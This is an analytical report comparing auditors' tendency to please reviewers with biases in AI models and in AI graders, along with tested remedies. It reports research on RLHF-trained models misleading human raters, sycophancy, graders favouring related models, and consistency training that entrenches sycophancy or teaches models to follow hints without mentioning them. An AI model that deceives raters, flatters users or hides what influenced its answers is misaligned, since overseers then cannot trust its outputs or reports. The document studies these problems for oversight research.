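The researchers attribute this to an "ironic rebound effect," in which trying to ignore information keeps it in mind. Psychologists have found something similar when judges tell jurors to disregard evidence. The effect should be stronger when people don't know how much to discount, and these reviewers had no way to tell whether to discount $10,000 or $1 million for the preparer's friendship with the controller.

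Reviewers may also have picked up the preparer's feelings and become more generous to a controller who sounded pleasant. They could have treated the controller's character as evidence about the accounts, although the case described the client's staff as competent and set the earlier relationship at a different company. With about 30 reviewers in each group, a few people could have changed the averages substantially. One reviewer who switched from no write-down to the full $1.2 million would raise a group's average by about $40,000.

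These results are hard to reconcile with Tan and Yip-Ow's, in which reviewers became less trusting when they saw signs of persuasion. The kind of warning may explain the difference. A reviewer who sees that a memo plays down a late payment knows which fact needs more weight. If reviewers hear that the preparer likes the controller, they have a reason for doubt but don't know which fact to reconsider.

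### People who judge AI answers

People who rate AI models' answers have much the same problem as audit reviewers, and often less time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge within a few minutes whether a model's answers were correct. Some answers came from models before training on human approval, and others from the same models afterward.

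The training made the models more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by about 18 points on programming tasks. The overall approval rate also rose, so on its own it would have looked like progress.

Wen and colleagues used small models that are now old, so their numbers are a poor guide to current systems. The problem could have eased as models became more accurate, since reviewers have fewer wrong answers to approve. But reviewers could also be approving a larger share of the wrong answers that remain, because those are more likely to concern questions they can't check.

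Training had changed the answers so that more of the wrong ones were of the kind these raters tended to miss. The raters may have been just as careful in both tests, so this failure differs from a fixed bias in the rater. An error rate that a developer measures for raters before training can therefore be too low afterward, just as an audit partner's record with ordinary files is a poor guide to how well that partner will review files that someone has shaped for them.

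### Biases in AI graders

An AI grader can read every answer in full and doesn't get tired, but irrelevant features can still affect its grades. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a student's writing style affects the grade. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each answer with grammar mistakes, in informal language, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were told to judge only whether the content was correct and to ignore style, and they graded every version from 1 to 10.

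| Change to the essay | Points lost with Llama | Points lost with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Style made little difference in mathematics and programming. The only statistically significant effect in these subjects was a loss of 0.4 points when Qwen graded mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. Style has more room to influence grades on essays because they have no single right answer. This resembles the claim that auditors conform more on loosely structured tasks, though the evidence for that claim was weaker.

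Whether the essay penalties were errors depends partly on how essay quality is defined, since many teachers would mark down an argumentative essay for slang. But the instructions explicitly asked the models to separate the argument from its expression, and they did not, possibly because they could not. Both graders are older models, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

Outside an experiment, style can also be evidence of quality. One of the former Big 4 auditors who rated the comments in *Coaching Today's Auditors* had seen a correlation between poor documentation and less effective audit work, so a reviewer who looks harder at a sloppy file may find more errors. But taking points off for the sloppiness itself penalizes people who did good work and wrote it up badly, and it favors preparers who are better at writing than at testing.

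AI graders may favor their own work or that of related models. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues compared the verdicts of early AI judges with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did. The gap was about 25% for Claude v1, but GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. The researchers thought they had too little data to be sure this was a real bias.

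Li and colleagues (2025) later found a less direct form of favoritism in *Preference Leakage*. They trained models on examples written by other models, then had AI judges compare the results. The judges tended to favor models trained on examples from the judge itself or a closely related model. A developer who uses the same family of models to write training examples and grade the results may therefore overestimate how much a model has improved.

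Related judges also miss some of the same errors. Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a question wrong on one test set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different developers. A panel of AI judges may therefore be closer to the case where 40 of 100 errors survive than to the one where 25 do.

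### When an AI grader remembers what someone wanted

Many AI assistants keep notes about their users between conversations, so an assistant grading a person's work may already have a record of what that person wants. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested how such notes affect five Claude models. In one condition, a user described a painful event, such as losing a job or a pet, and asked for kindness. In another, a user described a setback caused by feedback that had let errors through. Each model wrote its own notes about these conversations, then used them in a new session while judging unrelated work.

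After conversations about kindness, the models became more lenient when judging mathematical solutions that were all wrong and arguments that all contained a fallacy. The table shows some of the larger increases in the share of errors they missed.

| Work with an error | Model | Missed without notes | Missed with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical solutions | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 29.3% |
| | Opus 4.7 | 15.6% | 21.8% |
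| Arguments | Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% | 26.2% |
| | Fable 5 | 18.7% | 24.2% |

The shift was greater on matters of taste. The models compared pairs of poems, and the researchers attributed the weaker poem in each pair to the user. Sonnet 5 preferred the user's poem in 52.5% of pairs without notes and in 84% with them. Only Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 graded flawed mathematics olympiad proofs more generously with notes, by less than a fifth of a grade on a four-grade scale.

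The notes about rigor had a much larger effect on false alarms. Without the notes, no model claimed to find flaws in more than 4% of sound arguments. With them, the rate was 46% for Opus 4.8, 54% for Fable 5, 60% for Opus 4.7 and 65% for Sonnet 5. All five models also gave fully correct proofs lower grades with the notes.

The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers used only 40 sound arguments and had a Sonnet 4.6 judge score the models' feedback on them. The proof grades, which did not depend on a judge, shifted in the same direction. An assistant can reasonably be gentle with someone who asks for gentleness, but it can still tell a student that a solution is wrong, and it should not invent a flaw when grading critically.

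In the audit experiments, preparers adjusted their work to a reviewer's known preference, whereas here the reviewer adjusted its verdict to the preparer's preference, though nobody had asked for a higher or lower grade. About 48% of the notes on kindness and 92% of those on rigor contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, so the models had often drawn a general standard from a single conversation.

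### Trading missed errors for false alarms

A developer can also make an AI grader stricter by changing its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, and compares their verdicts with those of experts who read the same proposals. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B approved every sound proposal but flagged only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it flagged 55.6% of the unsound proposals but approved fewer of the sound ones, 74.4%.

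The published scores imply that about three-quarters of these proposals were unsound. About 27% of the proposals the model approved were sound with the standard prompt, and about 37% with the aggressive one. The aggressive prompt made the model more useful, but most of the proposals it approved were still unsound. In a set with few unsound proposals, the aggressive prompt could do more harm than good, because most of the proposals it led the model to reject would be sound.

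Llama 3.3 is two years old, so the rates are weak evidence of what a current model would do. But they show that an approval can provide almost no evidence that the work is sound. With the standard prompt, the model approved about 96% of what it read, and a developer who tested it only on sound work would have given it a perfect score.

### Judging which research is worth doing

A reviewer's errors are harder to measure when nobody knows the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better, using experienced researchers' preferences as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so a judge could not favor one over the other because a related model had written it.

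Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time.

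The best of the 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models' scores could easily have come from guessing. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, the best would typically have scored close to 60% too.

But Fable 5 was probably doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as the researchers let it reason longer, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored the proposals one at a time. It also agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions.

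On the other 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. The overall figures imply that Fable 5 chose the researchers' favorite in only about a quarter of these, which is much worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. A reviewer with this bias would reward a preparer for answering the request closely, even if another idea would be better research.

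Swapping the order of the two proposals also caused shifts of up to 25 percentage points in some models' stated probability that a proposal would win. Partners in Ricchiute's experiments were sensitive to the order of the evidence too. A developer can run an AI judge in both orders and average the results, as Baig and colleagues did, but a person who has read the proposals in one order can't judge them afresh in the other. The models that depended most on order still tended to score worse after averaging.

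Some models did better when they saw examples of the researchers' earlier judgments, and others did worse. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. A junior auditor who studies old review notes to learn a manager's taste does something similar. Both can get better at predicting what the reviewer will think without getting better at judging the work.

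The human standard is less reliable than the 77% suggests. Before discussion and filtering for confidence, researchers comparing pairs of proposals agreed with each other only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised agreement to 68%, and keeping only the pairs with a large gap in scores raised it further. The comparison with AI models therefore covers pairs on which experts had clear views, rather than ordinary pairs.

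Some of the disagreement was about how well a technique would work, but some arose because a researcher had misread a proposal. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for five groups of three proposals, or about six minutes per proposal, followed by an hour of discussion. More time might have raised agreement among the experts, and might also have changed which proposals they preferred.

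General ability doesn't guarantee agreement with experts about which research is worthwhile. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance at matching the experts' judgments. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with human researchers, partly because Fable 5 did better on proposals that answered different questions.

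## Remedies tested on auditors

Reviewers often fail to correct for a preparer's bias even when they know about it, so audit firms have good reason to prevent the bias in the first place. Researchers have tested changes to what preparers know about their reviewer, what they have to justify, how the review takes place and what the firm rewards. Many of these experiments measured the quality of audit work in general. Only a few tested whether a remedy made auditors less inclined to follow the known preference of a reviewer or firm.

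### Hiding the reviewer's view

A preparer who doesn't know which answer the reviewer favors can't shape the work to fit it. The evidence for withholding the reviewer's view is fairly good. Auditors who did not know their manager's view looked for problems much as auditors with a skeptical manager did. In Wilks's experiment, auditors who learned the partner's view only after rating the evidence agreed with it less than those who learned it before.

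A reviewer's view is hard to hide in a team that works together every day because, as Duh and colleagues point out, auditors learn over time what their supervisors prefer. In the earlier example of unpaid customer bills, a fairly clear hint about the reviewer's opinion, with a standard error of 10, put a gap of 20 between the honest report and the report most likely to match the reviewer. A much vaguer hint, with a standard error of 40, would reduce that gap to about 6. But if a preparer picks up 16 of these vague hints, with independent errors, their average has a standard error of 40/√16, or 10. If that average is also 70, the gap is again 20. A manager who never states an opinion could still give that many hints in a few weeks of questions and review notes.

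Audit teams do change, however. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, a working paper on auditors' incentives, cites archival research by Christensen and Newton (2017), which found that people who had not worked on the client the year before charged about half of the team's hours. Some of them will know the manager from other clients, but a firm could give the most debatable judgments to those who don't.

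Hiding the manager's view may also deprive the team of useful information. In the example, the loss is small, because an honest preparer who uses the clear hint reduces the standard error of the estimate only from 10 to about 9, and the reviewer can make the same adjustment later. The loss is greater if the manager also doesn't say where to look. A manager could reasonably tell the team that the client has had trouble with its stock counts without saying whether this year's inventory figure looks right.

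A firm might instead try to weaken one reviewer's influence by adding another audience, as in a joint audit, where two firms share responsibility for auditing the same company. In *Who's Watching?*, 47 senior auditors and partners from a Big Four firm worked on a going-concern case under a joint audit, ordinary internal review, or no review. The groups did not differ in how they reached their judgments, and the joint-audit group was the least skeptical. The groups were small, but the result does not support the idea that an outside audience makes auditors more careful.

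### Judging the process instead of the outcome

Outcome accountability requires people to justify the answer they reached, while process accountability requires them to justify how they reached it. If a reviewer judges only the conclusion, a preparer can do well by finding out which conclusion the reviewer likes. Agreeing with the reviewer should help the preparer less when the reviewer judges the method.

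Kim and Trotman (2015), in *The comparative effect of process and outcome accountability in enhancing professional scepticism*, compared the two kinds of accountability in auditing. Process accountability increased skepticism more, according to Zhou (2018) in *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives on Auditor Judgment*. Chang, Cheng and Trotman (2013) found a similar result outside auditing. They had people negotiate a level of service as customer and supplier, and those who had to justify their process reached agreements with lower joint costs.

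Comparing two kinds of accountability can't show whether one helps or the other does harm. Two psychology experiments, with 144 and 110 participants, compared people under process accountability with people who had no such requirement. Participants learned to estimate how poisonous invented bugs were from features such as leg length and the number of spots on their backs. After 20 of the 250 practice estimates, some had to explain their reasoning well enough for another person to reproduce the estimate.

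These explanations did not make their estimates more accurate, even in the second experiment, where the researchers expected a benefit because the task rewarded weighing each feature carefully. The only effect was that participants were slightly less confident just after explaining themselves. The researchers suggest that the advantage in earlier studies may have arisen because outcome accountability did harm. If so, an audit firm would gain more by no longer judging staff on their conclusions than by adding another form about their methods. But the participants had no reviewer to please, and they were all paid for accurate estimates, which may itself be a kind of outcome accountability.

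Process accountability may help reviewers more. In *The Effect of Process Accountability on the Evaluation of Audit Evidence* (2010), a Virginia Tech dissertation, practicing auditors reviewed a file online. Those who had to document their process found more errors and were less likely to agree with the preparer. They also read more and took longer.

Reviewers with process accountability found fewer errors when the client was high-risk than when it was low-risk. The dissertation suggests they were overloaded with information, based partly on how many people in this group dropped out and what they said afterward. The dropouts also make the main result less certain, because people who finish a demanding task may be more diligent than those who give up.

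Zhou tested process accountability on preparers who knew what someone wanted. In the study, 149 auditors from eight firms, nearly all seniors, judged whether a client's forecast of 7.8% revenue growth was reasonable. The client used the forecast to support the recorded value of its goodwill, the premium a company pays when it buys another business.

Before the task, the auditors read about a recent training session at their firm. In one version, the firm worried that auditors might carry out costly investigations when nothing suggested the client was wrong. In the other, it worried that they might accept the client's explanations uncritically. Because the preference came from the firm, a manager could not have hidden it by keeping quiet.

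Some auditors also learned at the start that they would have to justify their conclusion in a memo, and that the researchers would check whether their judgment process followed auditing standards. On an 11-point scale, the firm's preference moved the ratings of the forecast by 1.1 points without this requirement and 1.2 points with it. The requirement, a form of process accountability, showed no sign of helping, but the groups of 20 to 27 auditors were too small to rule out a substantial benefit.

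Zhou had expected accountability to help with one part of the task, choosing what to read. Auditing standards plainly require auditors to consider evidence on both sides, so a one-sided selection should be hard to defend. The auditors chose from a list of 14 items, of which six supported the forecast, six counted against it and two were neutral. Leaving out the neutral items, 48% of what accountable auditors opened supported the forecast when the firm wanted trust, compared with 37% when it wanted skepticism. Without accountability, the share was 37% in both cases. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that accountability helped.

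Zhou did not expect accountability to change how auditors interpreted the evidence, because the standards only tell them to be objective. When a criterion is that vague, people can find respectable arguments for different answers. A reviewer who wants process accountability to work should probably ask questions that have factual answers. For example, "Which evidence against the forecast did you read?" leaves less room for a skilled justification than "Did you evaluate the evidence objectively?"

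More accountability can strengthen a bias. Zhou cites Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher (2003), who studied a requirement that auditors discuss the quality of a client's accounting methods with its audit committee. Auditors who already had a reason to favor the client's method became more likely to accept it when they assessed its quality, apparently because they used the extra thought to justify it.

### Changing the form of review

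Zhou suggests that the accountability in this experiment may have been too weak, because auditors in practice may have to defend their work in person. *Electronic versus face-to-face review* (Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield, 2004) compared auditors who expected a face-to-face review with others who expected an electronic review or none. The face-to-face group made better judgments, felt more accountable and relied less on the previous year's workpapers, but were less efficient.

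Auditors who expected their supervisor to review the file electronically generally worked no differently from those who expected no review.

A weaker file can then mislead its reviewer. In *The Effects of Audit Review Format on Review Team Judgments*, Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel (2009) paired preparers with reviewers. With electronic review, reviewers generally had more poor documentation to recognize and compensate for, and their judgments were often worse as a result. In a 2006 conference version, Agoglia and colleagues wrote that reviewers were unable to compensate. The published wording is milder, so some reviewers probably could.

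These results seem to conflict with Duh's 2016 experiment, in which e-mail review made auditors' lists of evidence less slanted toward the manager's view. They could both be true if an electronic review feels much like no review, because preparers would then have less reason to please the manager and less reason to be careful.

A face-to-face review by someone whose view is unknown may avoid this trade-off. In the 2016 experiment, auditors who did not know their manager's view wrote longer lists when they expected to be reviewed in a meeting rather than by e-mail, and the longer lists were no more one-sided. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two forms of review took place in separate sessions.

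Auditors would probably welcome more meetings. Saucedo and Moolani (2025), in *How Interactive Dynamics in Audit Workpaper Reviews Drive Quality and Growth*, report that in surveys published before the pandemic, 92% of reviewers and 97% of preparers preferred to discuss review notes face to face. Remote work has since made such meetings less common. Saucedo and Moolani suggest sending the first comments electronically and then discussing them by video or in person. The experiments compared meetings with e-mail and electronic files, so it is unclear whether a video call would work more like a meeting or more like written comments.

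Duh and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which a heavy workload made reviewers more likely to choose electronic review when the risk of misstatement was low. When the risk was high, they preferred to meet however busy they were. Saving meetings for high-risk work is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but a meeting also puts the most pressure on a preparer who knows what the reviewer wants to hear.

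### Asking for skepticism

A partner who accepts that staff will try to please can also tell them that doubt is welcome. Carpenter and Reimers (2013), in *Professional Skepticism*, varied how much a partner emphasized skepticism and how many signs of fraud a case contained. According to a summary by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), audit managers whose partner strongly emphasized skepticism were more effective and efficient at identifying fraud risks and choosing relevant tests than those whose partner gave it little emphasis.

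This is encouraging because the managers had to pick out real risk factors and suitable tests, so the skepticism both changed the direction of their work and improved it.

The comparison was between strong and weak emphasis, so the difference could come from the harm done by a partner who seems not to care. Ying and Patel's experiment in China suggests this, since weak emphasis from a partner reduced skepticism but strong emphasis did not increase it. A firm might therefore gain most by stopping its partners from signaling that doubts are unwelcome.

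Asking auditors to be skeptical is easy, but it leads to work that takes time and effort. It can also bias that work, as it did in the lists that auditors wrote for skeptical managers. A team trying to impress a skeptic may annoy a client whose explanation is true.

The partner's request also competes with the firm's other demands. IFAC describes a survey by Westermann and colleagues (2015) in which auditors said that inspections and workpaper reviews made them more skeptical, while tight time budgets and excessive documentation made them less so. A staff auditor who is told to be skeptical and then hears complaints about hours has to guess which will count in the appraisal.

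### Rewarding skepticism that finds nothing

Supervisors often penalize auditors who are appropriately skeptical but find no misstatement. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) had supervisors evaluate a staff member who had investigated a problem. The staff member's judgments and actions were the same in every version, but supervisors gave better evaluations when the investigation turned up a misstatement. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment and found the same penalty. They also tried to reduce it and failed.

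*Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* reports that the penalty remained when the staff member had obtained a superior's approval before investigating, when the budget file explained the extra hours, and even when the client's audit committee was likely to protect the audit team from the costs. Psychologists have found the same tendency in judgments of medical decisions and gambles. People rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when the decision turned out well, although those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't count.

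Most investigations find nothing. The working paper cites Durney and colleagues (2014), who examined 160 samples that auditors had tested on 51 audits. Nearly 60% contained no misstatement, and in 90% the misstatement was at most 0.5% of the recorded balance. About a quarter of the auditors in the working paper's own experiment had never found a material misstatement.

A simple calculation shows what this does to the incentive. Suppose a share *p* of justified investigations finds a misstatement. An auditor's rating rises by *R* when that happens and falls by *C* when it doesn't. Investigating helps the auditor's rating on average only if

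$$pR > (1-p)C$$

If one investigation in ten finds an error, an auditor gains on average from investigating only if the reward for finding one is more than nine times the penalty for finding nothing. An auditor who understands this will investigate less, even if every supervisor sincerely praises those who catch errors.

The obvious remedy is to reward appropriate skepticism even when it takes time or loses goodwill and finds no misstatement, which the researchers call "costly skepticism." NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes three experiments in which Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested this remedy. The working paper is an earlier account of the first experiment.

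In that experiment, 112 audit seniors read that they had recently questioned a client's assumptions about how long its equipment would last. The extra work had turned up nothing, irritated the client and gone over budget. Their new manager then rated them as either meeting expectations or, as a reward, exceeding them. Next, they tested the client's sales and had to decide whether the figure needed more work. Sales had risen by 9%, while other measures, such as the number of customers and employees, had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%.

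The reward did not have the intended effect. Among auditors without it, the share who wanted more work rose from 35% when the warning sign was minor to 70% when it was severe. Among those with the reward, the share hardly changed with severity and was only 44% in the severe case. The rewarded auditors noticed the inconsistency but chose not to act on it, and they were less willing to tell their manager about a severe one.

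The published account reports that rewards reduced skepticism, but in the working paper, auditors with and without the reward were about equally likely overall to ask for more work. The researchers infer the harm from a statistical model in which the reward made auditors think they ranked higher among their peers, and those who thought so were less inclined to investigate. With about 18 auditors in each group, even the difference between 70% and 44% could fairly easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that a single reward did not help than that it did serious damage.

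The researchers think the auditors saw the reward as luck and chose not to risk being skeptical again. The rewarded auditors expected their manager to rate their next piece of work lower than they rated it themselves, while the others expected the reverse. A second experiment, with 36 auditors and 52 graduate students in accounting, gives this explanation some support. The auditors responded as before, but the reward did not surprise the students, who became more likely to follow up warning signs. Brazel concludes that auditors learn at work to see skepticism as risky.

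If so, rewards should work better when people can count on them. In the third experiment, half of 71 accounting students read that their supervisor consistently supported costly skepticism, and this led to a clearer increase in identifying and investigating warning signs. But students, unlike working auditors, have not spent years learning that supervisors punish fruitless investigations. The closest evidence from working auditors is a correlation in the first experiment. Seniors who had often received such rewards felt more motivated to be skeptical, but their experience did not eliminate the "quit while you're ahead" effect.

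In a survey of 127 audit supervisors, also in the working paper, those who expected their own superiors to reward them for a subordinate's costly skepticism evaluated that skepticism more favorably. A firm that wants seniors to reward fruitless investigations may therefore have to start with its partners. The researchers also suggest changing training cases, which usually contain a misstatement for the trainee to find. In some cases, a justified investigation could find nothing and the person who did it could still get a good evaluation.

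Consistent rewards would change which work pleases a reviewer, but they wouldn't make preparers care less about pleasing the reviewer. They would also directly add hours of work. Auditors might learn to display skepticism, for example by running easy extra tests that look good in the file.

### Reminding auditors why they like the work

Intrinsic motivation is the wish to do something for its own sake, such as out of curiosity or a desire to improve. An auditor focused on how interesting a problem is should care less about which answer the firm would like. Zhou took the idea partly from experiments with children, in which rewards tend to make creative work worse. The rewards had less effect on children who first watched videos about enjoying schoolwork.

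Telling auditors to be accurate does not seem to be enough. Zhou cites Austin, Hammersley and Ricci (2017), who found that giving auditors a goal of accuracy did not make them consider more of the evidence against management's assumptions. People who don't notice their own bias have no reason to think the instruction applies to them.

In Zhou's experiment, some auditors first ranked reasons for enjoying their job, while the others ranked reasons for eating at a restaurant. The table shows how reasonable each group thought the client's forecast was, on a scale from 1 to 11, including the groups with process accountability.

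| Remedy | Firm worried about costly investigations | Firm worried about uncritical acceptance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.32 | 4.19 | +1.13 |
| Process accountability | 5.15 | 3.96 | +1.19 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 4.52 | 4.92 | −0.40 |

After the auditors had thought about why they liked their work, their ratings no longer shifted toward the firm's preference. This is the most promising result among the direct tests of a remedy, but it is fragile. Zhou's main test gave a p value of 0.05, but it assigned no weight to the two groups with the remedy, so it mostly tested whether the firm's preference had influenced the groups without the remedy. The ordinary test of whether the remedy reduced that influence gave a p value of 0.07. Zhou's published figures imply a reduction of about 1.5 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6.

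Zhou also left out nine auditors who did not describe the firm's concern as the case presented it. Including them raises the p value of the main test to 0.18. Two of the nine objected that the firm should not have such a concern. Auditors who disagree with the firm may be among the least likely to follow its wishes, so leaving them out could make the firm's influence look stronger than it was.

The remedy also worked in an unexpected way. Without it, the firm's preference affected auditors' ratings but not their choice of evidence, so the remedy had no slant in the evidence to remove. Auditors given the remedy instead leaned toward evidence that went against the firm's preference. Of the supporting and opposing items they opened, 30% were supporting when the firm wanted trust, compared with 44% when it wanted skepticism. Zhou calls this an overcorrection that offset the firm's direct influence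 on the final judgment. A firm can't rely on the two biases to cancel out, because they may not be the same size in another case.

In the groups whose firm wanted more skepticism, auditors with the remedy trusted the forecast more than auditors without it (4.92 compared with 4.19). The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). If it is real, and a firm combined this exercise with a partner's call for skepticism, one might partly undo the other.

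Ranking a list takes little time, so the exercise would be worth testing again on a larger sample. The auditors did it just before the task, and nobody knows whether the effect would last through a busy season. Zhou suggests that firms could also encourage intrinsic motivation through training, leadership and more freedom at work, but the experiment did not test these.

### The remedies compared

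In the table, "direct" means auditors knew what a reviewer or firm wanted, and researchers measured whether the remedy changed how closely the auditors followed that preference. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from a related result, such as better work in general.

| Remedy | Sample | Effect | Cost or risk | Evidence on pleasing the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the reviewer's view, or reveal it late | Auditors in several experiments, including 78 in Duh and colleagues' | Less agreement with the reviewer and more attention to contrary evidence | Hard to keep up in a stable team; preparers lose some guidance | Direct |
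| Hold preparers to account for process | 93 auditors in the groups Zhou compared | No reduction detected | Time spent justifying the work | Direct, for a firm's preference |
| Hold reviewers to account for process | Practicing auditors | More errors found and less agreement with the preparer | Slower reviews and possible overload | Inferred |
| Review face to face instead of electronically | Auditors in two studies, one with paired preparers and reviewers | Better preparer judgments and files, and often better reviewer judgments | More time | Inferred |
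| Review by e-mail | 78 auditors | Less slanted lists of evidence, but no clear change in judgments | Shorter lists and probably less careful work | Direct |
| Have the partner ask for skepticism | Audit managers | Better identification of fraud risks and choice of tests | Extra work and possible false alarms | Inferred; it redirects the wish to please |
| Reward fruitless skepticism once | 112 audit seniors, then 36 auditors and 52 students | No benefit for auditors and possibly some harm; more follow-up by students | Auditors may treat the reward as luck | Inferred |
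| Reward it consistently | 71 accounting students | More warning signs identified and investigated | More hours; needs support from senior staff | Inferred |
| Remind auditors why they like the work | 96 auditors in the groups Zhou compared | The firm's influence on judgments disappeared, but the result is fragile | A few minutes; may overcorrect | Direct, for a firm's preference |

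## Remedies tested on AI models

AI developers can make a model forget a reviewer's remark, or have it judge the same case twice with no memory of the first time, and then retrain it on the difference between the two judgments. An audit firm can't make a staff auditor forget a partner's remark or an earlier judgment of the same client. Developers can also run thousands of trials, while auditing researchers have a few dozen volunteers. Even so, most of the developers' remedies have a counterpart in auditing, and some have the same weaknesses.

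### Taking the opinion out of the prompt

A developer could filter a user's opinion out of the prompt. If a user attaches a contract and writes "I'm fairly sure this is valid," a program could delete that sentence and send the contract to the model. This remedy is the closest match to having an audit manager withhold their opinion until the file is finished.

Opinions are hard to hide from AI models too. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, point out that clues to what a user wants can be spread throughout a text, with no single phrase to remove. Models pick up such clues well, and researchers can't yet reliably erase them from a model's internal activity. Deleting an opinion can also delete a fact. For example, cutting "I'm fairly sure it's valid because both directors signed it" would remove the information that both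 directors signed the contract.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) simulated a nearly perfect filter for the user's opinion. They gave a small model, Gemma 2 2B, multiple-choice questions in which the user favored a wrong answer. While the model read each prompt, they overwrote its internal activity with activity recorded when it read the same question without the opinion. The model then avoided the user's answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they overwrote only a single layer, it did so 65% of the time.

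The technique needs a copy of the question without the user's opinion, so it isn't a practical filter. But it suggests how much a developer could gain by withholding that opinion.

### Training a model to answer the same way

Consistency training leaves the opinion in the prompt and teaches the model not to follow it. The standard version has three steps.

1. The developer asks the model a question without any opinion and saves its answer.
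2. The developer adds an opinion to the question, such as a remark that the user likes answer A, which is wrong.
3. Training makes the model more likely to give the saved answer to the question with the opinion.

The developer needs no answer key, because the training uses the model's own answers. A second version trains the model's internal activity, rather than its words, to match what that activity would be without the opinion. Irpan and colleagues tested both versions. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer.

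| Model | Before training | After training on answers | After training on internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Even a model that ignored the user would sometimes pick the user's answer by mistake. Gemma 3 27B got 81.4% of the questions right when no one offered an opinion. If its mistakes fell evenly on the three wrong options, it would choose the user's wrong answer about 6% of the time, so the best possible score would be about 94%. Training on answers therefore removed a little under half of the user's influence on Gemma, and about 30% on Gemini 2.5 Flash by the same estimate.

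Training on the model's own answers hardly changed its accuracy on ordinary questions, but training Gemini 2.5 Flash on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%.

This training only partly resembles withholding a partner's opinion from an auditor. An auditor who never hears the opinion doesn't have to resist it, while the model reads the opinion and learns to disregard it. The model could also learn to ignore opinions that deserve some weight. If its original answer was wrong, the training teaches it to keep that answer.

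Consistency training can also make sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, first trained models to be sycophantic about arithmetic, confirming a user's wrong answer. Consistency training on answers then raised sycophancy by an average of 10.0 percentage points, though this could be due to chance. Consistency training on internal activity raised it by 18.8 points, with increases in 18 of 20 runs. The same two methods greatly reduced reward hacking in other models.

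Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan's results to how the models behaved before consistency training. Irpan's models usually behaved well when the prompt contained no opinion, so the training spread that good behavior. The models in the newer experiment often gave sycophantic answers even to these clean prompts, so the training spread sycophancy instead. It is unclear how those answers could be sycophantic, since the clean prompt they give as an example contains no user's answer to agree with. Still, the practical advice to reduce sycophancy by other means first is sensible.

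### Following the hint without mentioning it

Standard consistency training also teaches a model not to mention opinions in the prompt, including those it still follows. The model learns to reproduce a saved answer to a prompt with no opinion in it, so that answer never mentions one. Imran and colleagues found this effect in two models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. When a hint switched a model to the suggested answer, the model mentioned the hint much less often after training than before.

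They propose scoring only the choice of answer. The developer samples many responses with and without the hint and compares how often the model picks the suggested answer. If *p* is the rate with the hint and *p*₀ the rate without it, a response to the hinted prompt earns

$$r = -(p - p_0)(T - p)$$

where *T* is 1 if the response picks the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the rates are 40% and 5%. A response that follows the hint earns −0.35 × 0.60, or −0.21, and one that resists earns +0.14. As the two rates converge, the rewards shrink to zero. A response can discuss the hint at any length without affecting its score.

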